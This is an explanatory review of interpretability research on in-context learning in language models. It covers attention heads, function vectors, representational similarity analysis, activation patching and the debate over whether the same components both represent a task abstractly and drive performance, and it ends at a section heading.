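# The single-circuit hypothesis for in-context learning

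## In-context learning and how researchers look inside it

A large language model given the text "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" will very probably continue with "dirty". Two examples are enough, even though the prompt contains no instruction to produce opposites. In-context learning is this ability to perform a task shown by examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

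The term has a second use, which has caused some confusion. Earlier work often measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) of a long text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared that measure with accuracy on example-based tasks and found that the two depend on different parts of the model. The debate over the single-circuit hypothesis is about accuracy on tasks like the antonym one.

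A prompt can show the antonym relation in different formats. The examples could be in French, or they could be multiple-choice questions in which "clean" is followed by four lettered options and the right continuation is a letter, not a word. An internal representation is format-invariant if it stays the same when the language or question type changes but the relation doesn't. A model that handles antonyms in all these formats may have such a representation, and it may use that representation to get from "clean" to "dirty". Researchers need different kinds of measurement to check these two possibilities.

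### Attention heads, the residual stream and circuits

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector of numbers at each token position, and this vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer reads from it and adds a result back. For the last position in the prompt, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the work of layer ℓ as

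$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer, $m_\ell$ is the output of a block that works on each position separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's j-th attention head. An attention head is a unit that reads information from other positions in the text and adds a vector to the residual stream.

The model makes its prediction from the vector at the last position, which in the antonym prompt is the arrow after "clean". Whatever the model extracts from "hot → cold" has to reach that arrow, and attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. Researchers looking for the mechanism behind in-context learning have therefore concentrated on heads.

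Each head contributes a separate term to the sum in the equation, so a researcher can delete one head's term, replace it with another, or add up the terms of several heads and treat the total as a vector. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a single head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so two heads can easily write to separate parts of it and never interact. Finding two heads in the same layer is therefore not evidence that they work together.

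A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a computation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) defines a circuit by its simplest pattern, in which an earlier head writes something into the residual stream and a later head reads it. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. This circuit can repeat "cold" after a second "hot", but producing an antonym that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as "dirty", requires more than copying.

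Researchers use the word "circuit" loosely. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers usually show that a set of components is enough for a behaviour, without claiming that it is the smallest such set. Two teams could identify different circuits for producing antonyms and both be right by that standard.

### What a component's activity tells an observer

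Suppose a researcher records one head's output on many prompts and finds that she can tell from it whether the task was antonyms or plurals. This doesn't show whether the model would still answer "dirty" without the head. The head might write its information into a part of the residual stream that no later component reads, or an earlier layer might determine both the head's output and the model's answer.

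Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place the two findings on separate rungs of Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. Observation supports claims of association, but intervention is needed to support claims about what changes what. The researchers annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their methods supported. Much of this ambiguity comes from verbs such as "encodes", which can be read in either the weaker or the stronger sense.

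A common observational tool is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. The researcher freezes the model, collects its activations on labelled inputs, and trains a classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activations. In the running example, the classifier's input would be a head's output at the final arrow, and the label would be "antonym" or "plural". If the classifier is accurate on new prompts, the label can be decoded from that head's output.

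Low probe accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model lacks the information, because the model may represent it in different terms from the probe's labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a small model of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%.

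A probe's high accuracy does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects, even if the probe is linear. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the concern that a complex probe may infer features that the network itself does not use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that the busiest years of probing produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

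Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, dispenses with the classifier. It comes from neuroscience, where *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed it as a way to compare brain recordings with computational models whose units do not match up one to one. The trick is to stop comparing activity patterns directly and to compare instead which stimuli each system treats as alike. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, applied the method to attention heads, in three steps:

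1. Record the head's output on every prompt, and compute the cosine similarity of each pair of outputs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
2. Build a second matrix of the same shape, with a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a concept and a 0 for every other pair, whatever their formats.
3. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two matrices, using each pair of prompts once. The result is the head's concept score.

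Four prompts are enough to show how this works. They are the antonym prompt and a plural prompt ("cat → cats, dog → dogs, tree →"), each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice version, and they form six pairs. The similarities below are invented. Head A groups the prompts by concept, and head B groups them by format.

| Pair of prompts | Same concept? | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
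| Plural open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of raw values. Tied values get the average of the ranks they share, so in the 0/1 column the four zeros get 2.5 each and the two ones get 5.5 each. For head A, the same-concept pairs have the top two ranks, 6 and 5, and the correlation is 0.83. That is the highest score possible with these six pairs, because six distinct similarities can't perfectly match a column with ties. For head B, the same-concept pairs have ranks 3 and 2, and the correlation is −0.41. If the researcher instead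 uses a matrix that marks same-format pairs, head A scores −0.41 and head B scores 0.83.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends Kendall's τ-a over Spearman's coefficient for comparing a yes-or-no model with a more detailed one, because ties inflate the cruder model's Spearman score. This matters less when ranking many heads against one fixed 0/1 matrix, because both coefficients put the heads in the same order as long as no two similarities are equal.

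RSA is also limited in a subtler way, because it scores the overall layout of a head's outputs. If those outputs differ enormously between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, but only slightly and reliably between antonyms and plurals, a probe could easily decode the concept from them. The concept score would still be low because format dominates the similarities. A low score therefore does not show that the concept is missing, though a high score is evidence that the head's outputs are organised mainly by concept.

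### What happens when someone changes it

In ablation, the bluntest intervention, the researcher removes a head's contribution, runs the antonym prompt again and checks how far the probability of "dirty" has fallen. Setting the head's output to zero is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value that may push the rest of the network into a state it never normally enters. Many researchers therefore replace the output with its average over a large set of prompts. This method, called mean ablation, keeps what the head contributes on every prompt and removes what varies between prompts.

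Activation patching is a more selective method that copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. For the antonym task, the researcher uses a clean prompt and a scrambled one, such as "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", in which the examples no longer show a consistent relation. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves a head's output, then runs the scrambled prompt, replacing that head's output with the saved one. If "dirty" becomes more likely, the saved output carried information that was missing from the scrambled examples.

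Todd and colleagues turned this into a score for every head in a model. In place of the output from a single clean run, they used the head's average output over many clean prompts for the same task, written $\bar a^{\,t}$ for task t. Averaging washes out the particular words and keeps what the prompts share, which is the task and also, if every prompt has the same layout, the layout. The causal indirect effect (CIE) of head a on one scrambled prompt $\tilde p$ with right answer y is the gain in probability:

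$$\mathrm{CIE}(a \mid \tilde p) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of these gains, first over the scrambled prompts $\tilde P_t$ of each task and then over the set of tasks T:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|} \sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t} \mathrm{CIE}(a \mid \tilde p)$$

In an example with invented numbers, patching a head raises the right answer's probability on two scrambled antonym prompts from 0.10 to 0.22 and from 0.06 to 0.14. These gains of 0.12 and 0.08 have a mean of 0.10. On two scrambled plural prompts, the gains are 0.03 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.02. The head's AIE is the average of the two means, or 0.06. A head with a mean gain of 0.06 on each task would have the same AIE, so the AIE alone cannot show whether a head helps mainly on one task or equally on both.

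The score also depends on what the scrambling destroys. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds only components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Both versions of the antonym prompt are in English and call for a one-word answer, so a head that handles either feature will show no effect. Scrambling may not remove the task completely. When Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on six tasks that included antonyms, it still gave the right answer to 39.1% of prompts with shuffled examples, against 5.5% with no examples. The test set included only queries that GPT-J could answer when given ten proper examples.

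Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to change what the model does. The researcher picks a layer $\ell$, a vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, and replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v$ while the model runs. Todd and colleagues used the patching results to pick the ten of GPT-J's 448 heads with the highest AIE, then summed those heads' average outputs for a task. They called the sum a function vector, and the heads are now known as function-vector heads. Then they gave GPT-J a bare query ("clean" with no examples) and added the vector about a third of the way up the network. Accuracy over the six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. A vector made by averaging the whole residual stream, without selecting heads, reached only 9.5%.

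### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour fail, and sufficient if inserting its output produces the behaviour where it was absent. The function-vector experiment showed sufficiency. Yin and Steinhardt tested necessity by applying mean ablation to 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing between 1% and 20% of the heads at a time. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on example-based tasks far more than removing randomly chosen heads did.

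The two tests can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a pair of toy circuits. Suppose the model outputs "dirty" only if heads P and Q are both working. Patching P's clean output into a scrambled run has no effect because Q's output is still scrambled, and the same is true of patching Q alone. Each head would get an AIE of zero, even though removing either from a clean run breaks the behaviour. Now suppose either head is enough by itself. Patching in the clean output of P or Q restores "dirty", but removing just one from a clean run does no harm because the other is still working.

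The second arrangement occurs in real models. Researchers have found backup heads, which do little on a task until someone disables the heads that normally perform it. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A weak ablation result may therefore mean either that a head does nothing or that it has a substitute.

Patching can also mislead researchers when heads act in sequence. If P writes something that Q reads several layers later, Q's output from a clean run already contains the result of P's work. Patching Q alone can then restore the answer, and P may appear to contribute nothing when patched alone. A refinement called path patching lets a patched activation affect only one chosen later component, so researchers can check whether P acts through Q.

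Even clear evidence of both sufficiency and necessity supports less than people tend to claim. Sufficiency always depends on the rest of the network being in place. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, and concluded that the vector triggers the task while later computation carries it out. Joshi and colleagues accept steering as evidence that a vector can influence behaviour, but not as proof that the model ordinarily uses the same vector for the same purpose, because the vector may mix several concepts and other vectors may work equally well. They also treat necessity as a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, which an average drop in accuracy over many prompts does not establish.

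### The single-circuit hypothesis

Researchers can use these tools to test the guess about antonyms. With RSA, they can find heads whose outputs group prompts by concept across formats, and with patching, they can find heads whose outputs raise the probability of "dirty". The single-circuit hypothesis is that the same components both represent a task abstractly and make the model perform it. Opiełka and colleagues gave the hypothesis its name and stated it as the claim that "format-invariant representations are what primarily enable" in-context learning. They named it in order to challenge it, after an experiment in which the two searches found largely different heads.

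## The view that one circuit does both jobs

Researchers worked with the single-circuit hypothesis for several years before it had a name, and their papers differ in how much they commit to.

In the strongest form of the hypothesis, the same heads do both jobs. If so, the heads in a model that rank highest by AIE will also rank highest by concept score.

In a weaker form of this view, the vector that several heads produce together does both jobs, even if no single head does. One head might write the part of the vector that stays the same across formats, while another writes the part that later layers respond to. Their sum would represent the antonym relation and also make the model answer "dirty".

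In its weakest form, the hypothesis is only that performance depends mainly on the abstract representation, whichever heads hold it. This would still be true if an early head marked the prompt as an antonym task and a different, later head used that mark to raise the probability of "dirty". Opiełka and colleagues named and challenged this form. They found two largely separate sets of heads, which is direct evidence against the claim that the same heads do both jobs. The finding counts against the weakest form only if the abstract heads don't feed the causal ones.

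Few authors state any of these claims outright. Todd and colleagues come closest to stating the claim about the vector. They ask whether any hidden state encodes the task, and they describe function vectors as "compact, causal internal vector representations of function abstractions", a phrase that covers both jobs. Similarly, *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) says that if a single vector can both represent a task for arbitrary inputs and execute it, language models might have a kind of systematic representation. Opiełka and colleagues cite five more works from 2024 and 2025 that, in their reading, treat function vectors as encoding the underlying concept.

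*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) makes the claim about heads, but only for rules over arbitrary tokens. It also concludes that reasoning in language models depends on abstract mechanisms, which is close to the claim that abstraction enables performance. Yin and Steinhardt claim less. They show that function-vector heads drive performance and describe the heads' outputs as an encoding of the task, but they call it speculation that these heads compute something more abstract.

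### From induction heads to function vectors

The induction head, which does the copying in an induction circuit, was the first candidate for a general mechanism of in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied it in small attention-only models. Induction heads appeared during training just as the models got better at using context, and ablating them made the models worse at it. Ablating most other heads seemed, if anything, to improve the models' use of context.

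Olsson and colleagues, though, measured how much prediction improved over a long text, not accuracy on example-based tasks. An induction head could contribute to the antonym task only if it matched something more abstract than tokens, a possibility they also raised.

In 2023 two concurrent studies found vectors that looked more like representations of the task itself. Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt with examples, at one middle layer. When they wrote this "task vector" over the residual stream of a prompt with no examples, the model still performed the task. Todd and colleagues built their function vectors from selected attention heads and added them to the residual stream without overwriting it. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) used both methods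 and concluded that they extract similar task representations. Both kinds of vector tended to work only when taken from the colon just before an answer. However, the researchers could not yet get function vectors to induce tasks in Gemma 3 models when the prompt had no examples.

In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, inserting the vector raised average accuracy on six tasks from 8.2% to 83.8%. This was striking because the word "clean" alone doesn't show whether the model should give an antonym, a plural or a French translation, so the vector had to supply that information. The vector was unlikely to contain the answer itself, because it was an average over many prompts and the query was new.

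The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues prompted GPT-J with "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", replacing x with a real word. The model produced the antonym within five tokens 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Even when the sentence was worded to elicit a synonym, the vector raised the rate of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%. Across the six tasks and 20 other prompt layouts with different prefixes and separators, the vectors raised accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%, though the results varied a good deal between layouts.

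Function vectors often promote words from a task's output vocabulary, such as French words for a translation task. But a function vector seems to be more than a set of likely answers, because Todd and colleagues could not reconstruct a working vector from the vocabulary information alone.

A comparison by Todd and colleagues suggests caution about concluding from these results that researchers had found the model's representation of the task. They liken a function vector to a function reference in programming, a short label that lets a program call a procedure stored elsewhere. A program can have several labels for one procedure. Similarly, a model might use one vector to start producing antonyms after open-ended examples and a different vector after multiple-choice examples. Each vector would pass the insertion test, but neither would be format-invariant.

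### Which heads drive performance

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two candidate mechanisms by giving every head in their 12 models an induction score and a function-vector score. For the induction score, they used a random sequence of 50 tokens repeated once and measured how strongly each head attended, during the repeat, to the token that had followed the current one the first time. The function-vector score is the head's average indirect effect (AIE).

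In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by AIE did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. Yet in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for AIE. A researcher who ablates many induction heads will therefore also remove some function-vector heads, and could easily attribute the function-vector heads' effect to the induction heads.

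To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing function-vector heads did about as much harm as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still cut accuracy heavily, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds mattered about equally.

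The researchers chose the heads using 26 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others, four of which were variations on existing tasks. Heads that matter for tasks not used to choose them are probably doing something general, as the single-circuit view would predict. But a general mechanism could pass task information along without holding it in an abstract form.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through the training of seven Pythia models, which have public checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and the researchers saw no change in the other direction. They suggest that learning to copy helps a model develop a more complex mechanism.

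They suspect that this mechanism is more abstract because it develops later and sits in slightly deeper layers, but neither observation measures how the heads represent a task. Accuracy on example-based tasks also began to rise as the induction heads developed, well before step 16,000, so the function-vector heads can't account for all of the improvement. The study strongly supports the causal half of the single-circuit view but barely tests the representational half.

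### Abstract rules over arbitrary tokens

Yang and colleagues tested both halves on a task where memorised associations are of little help. Each example has three tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The third token repeats the first under the ABA rule and the second under the ABB rule. After "iac ^ ilege ^ iac" and "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest", the correct completion of "ks ^ ixe ^" is "ks". Llama 3.1 70B, the main model in the study, completed 95% of such prompts correctly after two examples.

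The researchers proposed that the model does this in three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the tokens within each example and label the third one by its role. The label is A if it repeats the first token and B if it repeats the second.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, collect these labels at the final position and predict the next label.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token in the unfinished example that has the predicted label and raise its probability.

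To find the heads in the first two stages, the researchers needed a version of activation patching that doesn't pick out heads that only carry the answer. They paired each ABA prompt with an ABB prompt that had the first two tokens of every example swapped. The unfinished example "ks ^ ixe ^" becomes "ixe ^ ks ^", so the answer to both prompts is "ks". Copying a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt changes nothing if the head carries the token "ks". If the head carries the rule, the model applies ABB to "ks ^ ixe ^" and shifts towards "ixe".

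The score for a head measures that shift. Let $f(c)[y]$ be the logit of token $y$ on prompt $c$, which is the raw score that the model later converts to a probability. Let $c^*$ be the prompt with the head patched, $y$ the original answer ("ks") and $y^*$ the answer under the other rule ("ixe"). Then

$$s = \big(f(c^*)[y^*] - f(c^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c)[y^*] - f(c)[y]\big)$$

To take invented numbers, if "ixe" trails "ks" by 6 points before patching and by 4.5 points afterwards, the head scores 1.5. To test for retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule fixed and swapped the tokens in the unfinished example, so that only heads carrying the literal answer would score.

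Only a small share of heads scored significantly, and they lay in the expected order. When the researchers ablated heads starting from the top of any of the three lists, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had to remove almost every head in the model to do the same damage by ablating low-scoring heads in the same layers.

They then examined the outputs of the high-scoring heads. RSA showed that the outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads grouped mainly by role, with some grouping by token, so they are not purely abstract. But a classifier trained on these outputs to tell ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on prompts made from entirely different tokens, so part of the output identifies the rule regardless of the tokens. This is the best evidence that the same heads do both jobs, although the researchers looked only at heads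 they had already picked for their causal effect.

Yang and colleagues link symbolic induction heads to function vectors through a correlation. They computed every head's AIE on the ABA and ABB tasks and compared it with the head's score as a symbolic induction head. The correlation was 0.82 in the first version of the paper and 0.86 in the extended version. They concluded that function vector heads and symbolic induction heads are "essentially the same set of attention heads". The correlation between ordinary and symbolic induction heads was only 0.13 in the first version and 0.11 in the extended one.

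A few high-scoring heads can produce a correlation as high as 0.82, because most of Llama 3.1 70B's 5,120 heads score near zero on both measures. For this reason, Yin and Steinhardt did not base their own comparison on correlations across all heads. Both scores also come from patching, so the correlation shows that two causal searches agree. The evidence about representation comes from the RSA and the classifier.

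In the extended version, Yang and colleagues computed the AIE at the third token of each example instead of at the end of the prompt. It correlated with the scores of symbol abstraction heads (0.47) but hardly at all with those of symbolic induction heads (0.06). They infer that abstraction heads compute a function vector for each example and that symbolic induction heads combine these vectors at the final position. If so, the "one circuit" has at least two groups of heads working on the representation.

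The researchers also extended the work to 13 models from four families. All the models that did well on the task had the three kinds of heads, in the same order. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads.

They found the same three stages in letter-string analogies and in verbal analogies based on antonyms and synonyms. But on verbal analogies, the scores correlated weakly or even negatively between relations. The model seems to follow a similar procedure for antonyms and synonyms but use partly different heads. We therefore can't assume that the 0.82 figure holds for the antonym task.

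### Putting a function vector in the circuit

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used an intervention instead of a correlation. The main model was Gemma 2-2B, which is much smaller and needs up to ten examples to do the ABA task reliably. Wessel took 29 heads that passed a significance test on the patching scores, averaged each head's output over correctly answered ten-example prompts, and summed the averages into one vector per rule. The test prompts contained only two tokens, such as "ks ^ ixe ^", and no examples. These prompts have no right answer, so accuracy means how often the output fits the chosen rule.

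Wessel added the vector at layer 12 of 26 and then repeated the test with either the symbolic induction heads or the retrieval heads set to zero.

| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Function vector added | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Vector added, symbolic induction heads removed | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Vector added, retrieval heads removed | 13.0% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0% | 0.5% |

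The vector fully replaced the symbolic induction heads on ABB, where removing them made no difference, but only partly replaced them on ABA. Under both rules, removing the retrieval heads eliminated most of the effect, which fits the earlier finding that a function vector triggers a task that later layers carry out. The experiment doesn't establish that the retrieval heads read the vector directly, because any route to the answer may have to pass through the heads that fetch a token from the prompt.

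The 86% also depended on Wessel multiplying the vector by 25. At its natural size, the vector raised ABA accuracy only from 1% to 2%, and at 100 times that size, accuracy fell to 21.5%. The random vector shows that adding a large vector in an arbitrary direction is not enough. Still, a vector that must be amplified this much is weaker evidence about what the model ordinarily does.

In a second experiment, which stayed closer to normal operation, Wessel copied the outputs of seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads, without amplifying them, from a ten-example prompt into a prompt with no examples. Rule-following rose from 1% to 56% on ABA and from 7.5% to 72.5% on ABB. Given the same two tokens, the model repeated the first or the second depending on which rule the ten examples had followed. Copying the retrieval heads alone gave only 17.5% on ABA, so the full patch did more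 than insert a finished answer.

Wessel also checked whether the symbolic induction heads' outputs carry over between prompts with no tokens in common, and here the three models in the study differed. The receiving prompts had one ABA example each:

- In Llama 3.1-8B, patching raised accuracy from 59.5% to 83%, whether or not the ten-example prompt shared tokens with the receiving one.
- In Gemma 2-2B, patching raised accuracy from 16.5% to 70.5% with shared tokens and to 54% without them. The second gain is 69% of the first.
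- In Qwen 3-4B, accuracy went from 27% to 82.5% with shared tokens and to 56% without them, or 52% of the gain.

This test bears directly on the single-circuit hypothesis because it measures how much of a head's causal effect comes from the abstract part of its output. In Llama essentially all of it did, while in Qwen nearly half of the gain depended on the particular tokens. A claim that abstract representations "mainly" enable performance would therefore be secure for Llama but marginal for Qwen, even on a task designed to isolate abstraction.

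### When training produces an abstract representation

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences so they could control the training data. Each prompt had one complete example and one unfinished one. Using patching, they identified three heads in an early layer as symbol abstraction heads. They then used RSA to show that these heads' outputs were similar for prompts with the same rule, regardless of the tokens, so the heads with a causal effect again also represented the rule abstractly.

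Li and Webb found no symbolic induction or retrieval heads in the rest of the circuit. Instead, their models stored the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of the residual stream, then rotated those parts depending on the rule so that the right token ended up where the output layer would read it.

To compare models trained on different data, the researchers measured whether an abstract representation of the rule controlled the answer. They averaged the residual stream at the third token of the example over many ABA prompts to get a vector $\hat e_A$, and over matching ABB prompts to get $\hat e_B$. On a new ABA prompt, they then changed the residual stream $z$ at that token, in every layer $\ell$ at once:

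$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \hat e_{A,\ell} + \hat e_{B,\ell}$$

They did the reverse for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the fraction of prompts on which the model switches to the other rule's answer. Because the vectors are averages and the test prompts use new tokens, the flip rate can be high only if the representation doesn't depend on particular tokens and affects the model's answer.

| What the researchers varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
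|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Vocabulary, with two rules | 100 tokens: 5% | 500 or more: near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of tokens with a fixed role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The models trained on 200 examples also failed on new prompts, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The models trained on tokens with fixed roles are more informative. In their training data, some tokens appeared only as A and others only as B, so a model could learn each token's role without learning the rule. These models scored near the maximum on new prompts of the same kind, but their flip rate was near zero. When the researchers reversed the roles at test time, models with a 100-token vocabulary failed, as expected if they had learned the tokens' roles instead of the rule.

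A model can therefore perform an in-context task very well without an abstract representation that controls its answers. Whether it develops one depends on the data. Some models with small vocabularies first learned the task without one and acquired it only after much longer training. The single-circuit hypothesis could then be true of one task in a model and false of another, depending on how varied the relevant training text was. This conclusion is extrapolated from small models on an artificial task, and Li and Webb leave open how this process occurs in large models.

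The flip rate also can't settle the claim about heads, because the intervention changes the whole residual stream at one position. Li and Webb trained a network with no attention, and its flip rate was 100% in all five runs.

### Antonyms in three languages

The work on ABA rules replaces tokens but never changes the language. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed the language in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They analysed features, which are components of a more interpretable substitute network that they had trained to imitate parts of the model. Features tend to become active for recognisable things, such as the idea of smallness or a request for an opposite.

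The three prompts activated many of the same features for "small" and for the antonym relation, along with others that tracked the language. When the researchers suppressed the antonym features and inserted synonym features from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model produced the word for "cold" in each language.

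This is good evidence for an antonym representation that is shared between languages and affects the answer. It supports the claim about heads less well than the claims about vectors and about what enables performance, because features are not heads. The prompts explicitly asked for an opposite and gave no examples, so the model did not have to work out the task from a pattern, and the result is not quite evidence about in-context learning.

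### Changing the tokens and changing the format

The experiments on ABA rules show a good deal about tokens but nothing about question format, because every prompt has the same layout. Lindsey and colleagues varied the language but always asked the model to complete a sentence.

A simple invented case shows why this matters. Suppose one head writes a vector with four numbers, and its output depends on both the task and the format:

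- antonyms, open-ended: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- plurals, open-ended: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- antonyms, multiple-choice: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- plurals, multiple-choice: (0, 0, 0, 1)

The head's two vectors for antonyms, one for open-ended prompts and one for multiple-choice prompts, are at right angles, and nothing in its output represents antonyms regardless of format. A researcher who uses only one format will miss this. Within that format, the head's outputs have a similarity of 1 for prompts with the same task and 0 for prompts with different tasks, whatever words appear in them, and a classifier will separate the tasks perfectly on new words. If later layers respond to these vectors, patching will also show a strong causal effect. The head will then look like a perfect example of one component doing both jobs.

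The sentence experiments by Todd and colleagues come closer to testing format, because they tested whether a vector taken from lists of examples has an effect in ordinary prose. But a representation is format-invariant only if the model also produces the same vector by itself when the examples arrive in a different format. Checking this requires extracting vectors from both formats and comparing them, which Opiełka and colleagues did in four models, including the Llama 3.1 70B that Yang and colleagues had studied.

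## The view that representing and causing are separate

At ICLR 2026, Opiełka and colleagues reported that the heads that make a model produce antonyms are mostly different from the heads whose outputs stay similar across English word pairs, French word pairs and multiple-choice questions. The combined output of the first group is called a function vector, and the function vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles to each other. If those heads also represented the antonym relation abstractly, their function vectors should be much the same in every format.

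Opiełka and colleagues conclude that language models do form abstract representations of relations but perform in-context tasks mainly by more format-specific means. In the paper, they call the two sets of heads largely distinct and take this to suggest different mechanisms. On their conference poster, they go further and call abstract representations "mechanistically separate from causal representations". Two different sets of heads can't establish the poster's claim by themselves, since one set could still feed into the other.

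### The 2025 preprint

The argument began with a study of analogy, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), which defined abstraction as format-invariance. No real network is likely to be perfectly invariant, so the researchers measured how similar a model's vectors for the same relation were in different formats. They used two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and three verbal relations: antonyms, translations and categories (table → furniture).

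Function vectors for the same relation were similar across languages, but those for multiple-choice prompts clustered together regardless of the relation. This might have been because the researchers had found the function-vector heads without using multiple-choice prompts. To check, they repeated the patching with antonym prompts in all three formats, and 89% of the top 100 heads stayed the same. They concluded that activation patching itself missed the abstract heads.

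The researchers did find such heads with RSA. They summed the outputs of the three heads with the highest concept scores and called the sum a concept vector. Concept vectors for one relation had a mean similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

The preprint also reports that 132 of the answers to 300 open-ended prompts were incorrect, and that the concept vectors for such prompts could still identify the relation. Opiełka and colleagues inferred that concept heads detect a relation whether or not the model goes on to use it. This is weak evidence for separation, because a model can detect that a prompt calls for an antonym without having learned the antonym of a rare word, and every version of the single-circuit hypothesis allows for that. If anything, another result in the preprint counts against separation, since concept scores and accuracy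 rose together as the number of examples went from one to five, then both levelled off.

The results for the relations "previous" and "next" are better evidence for separation. The researchers tested these relations with familiar lists (Monday → Tuesday) and with puzzles in which the answer is the item just before or after a star. The larger Llama model got 98% of the list items and 62% of the puzzles right. Yet no head had a concept score above 0.16 for these relations, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for the verbal ones. The model apparently did these tasks without a format-invariant representation, or at least without one that RSA can detect. The researchers acknowledge that their methods would miss a nonlinear representation. Also, coming after Monday in a memorised week and standing next to a star in a string may not be the same relation.

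### Ranking every head twice

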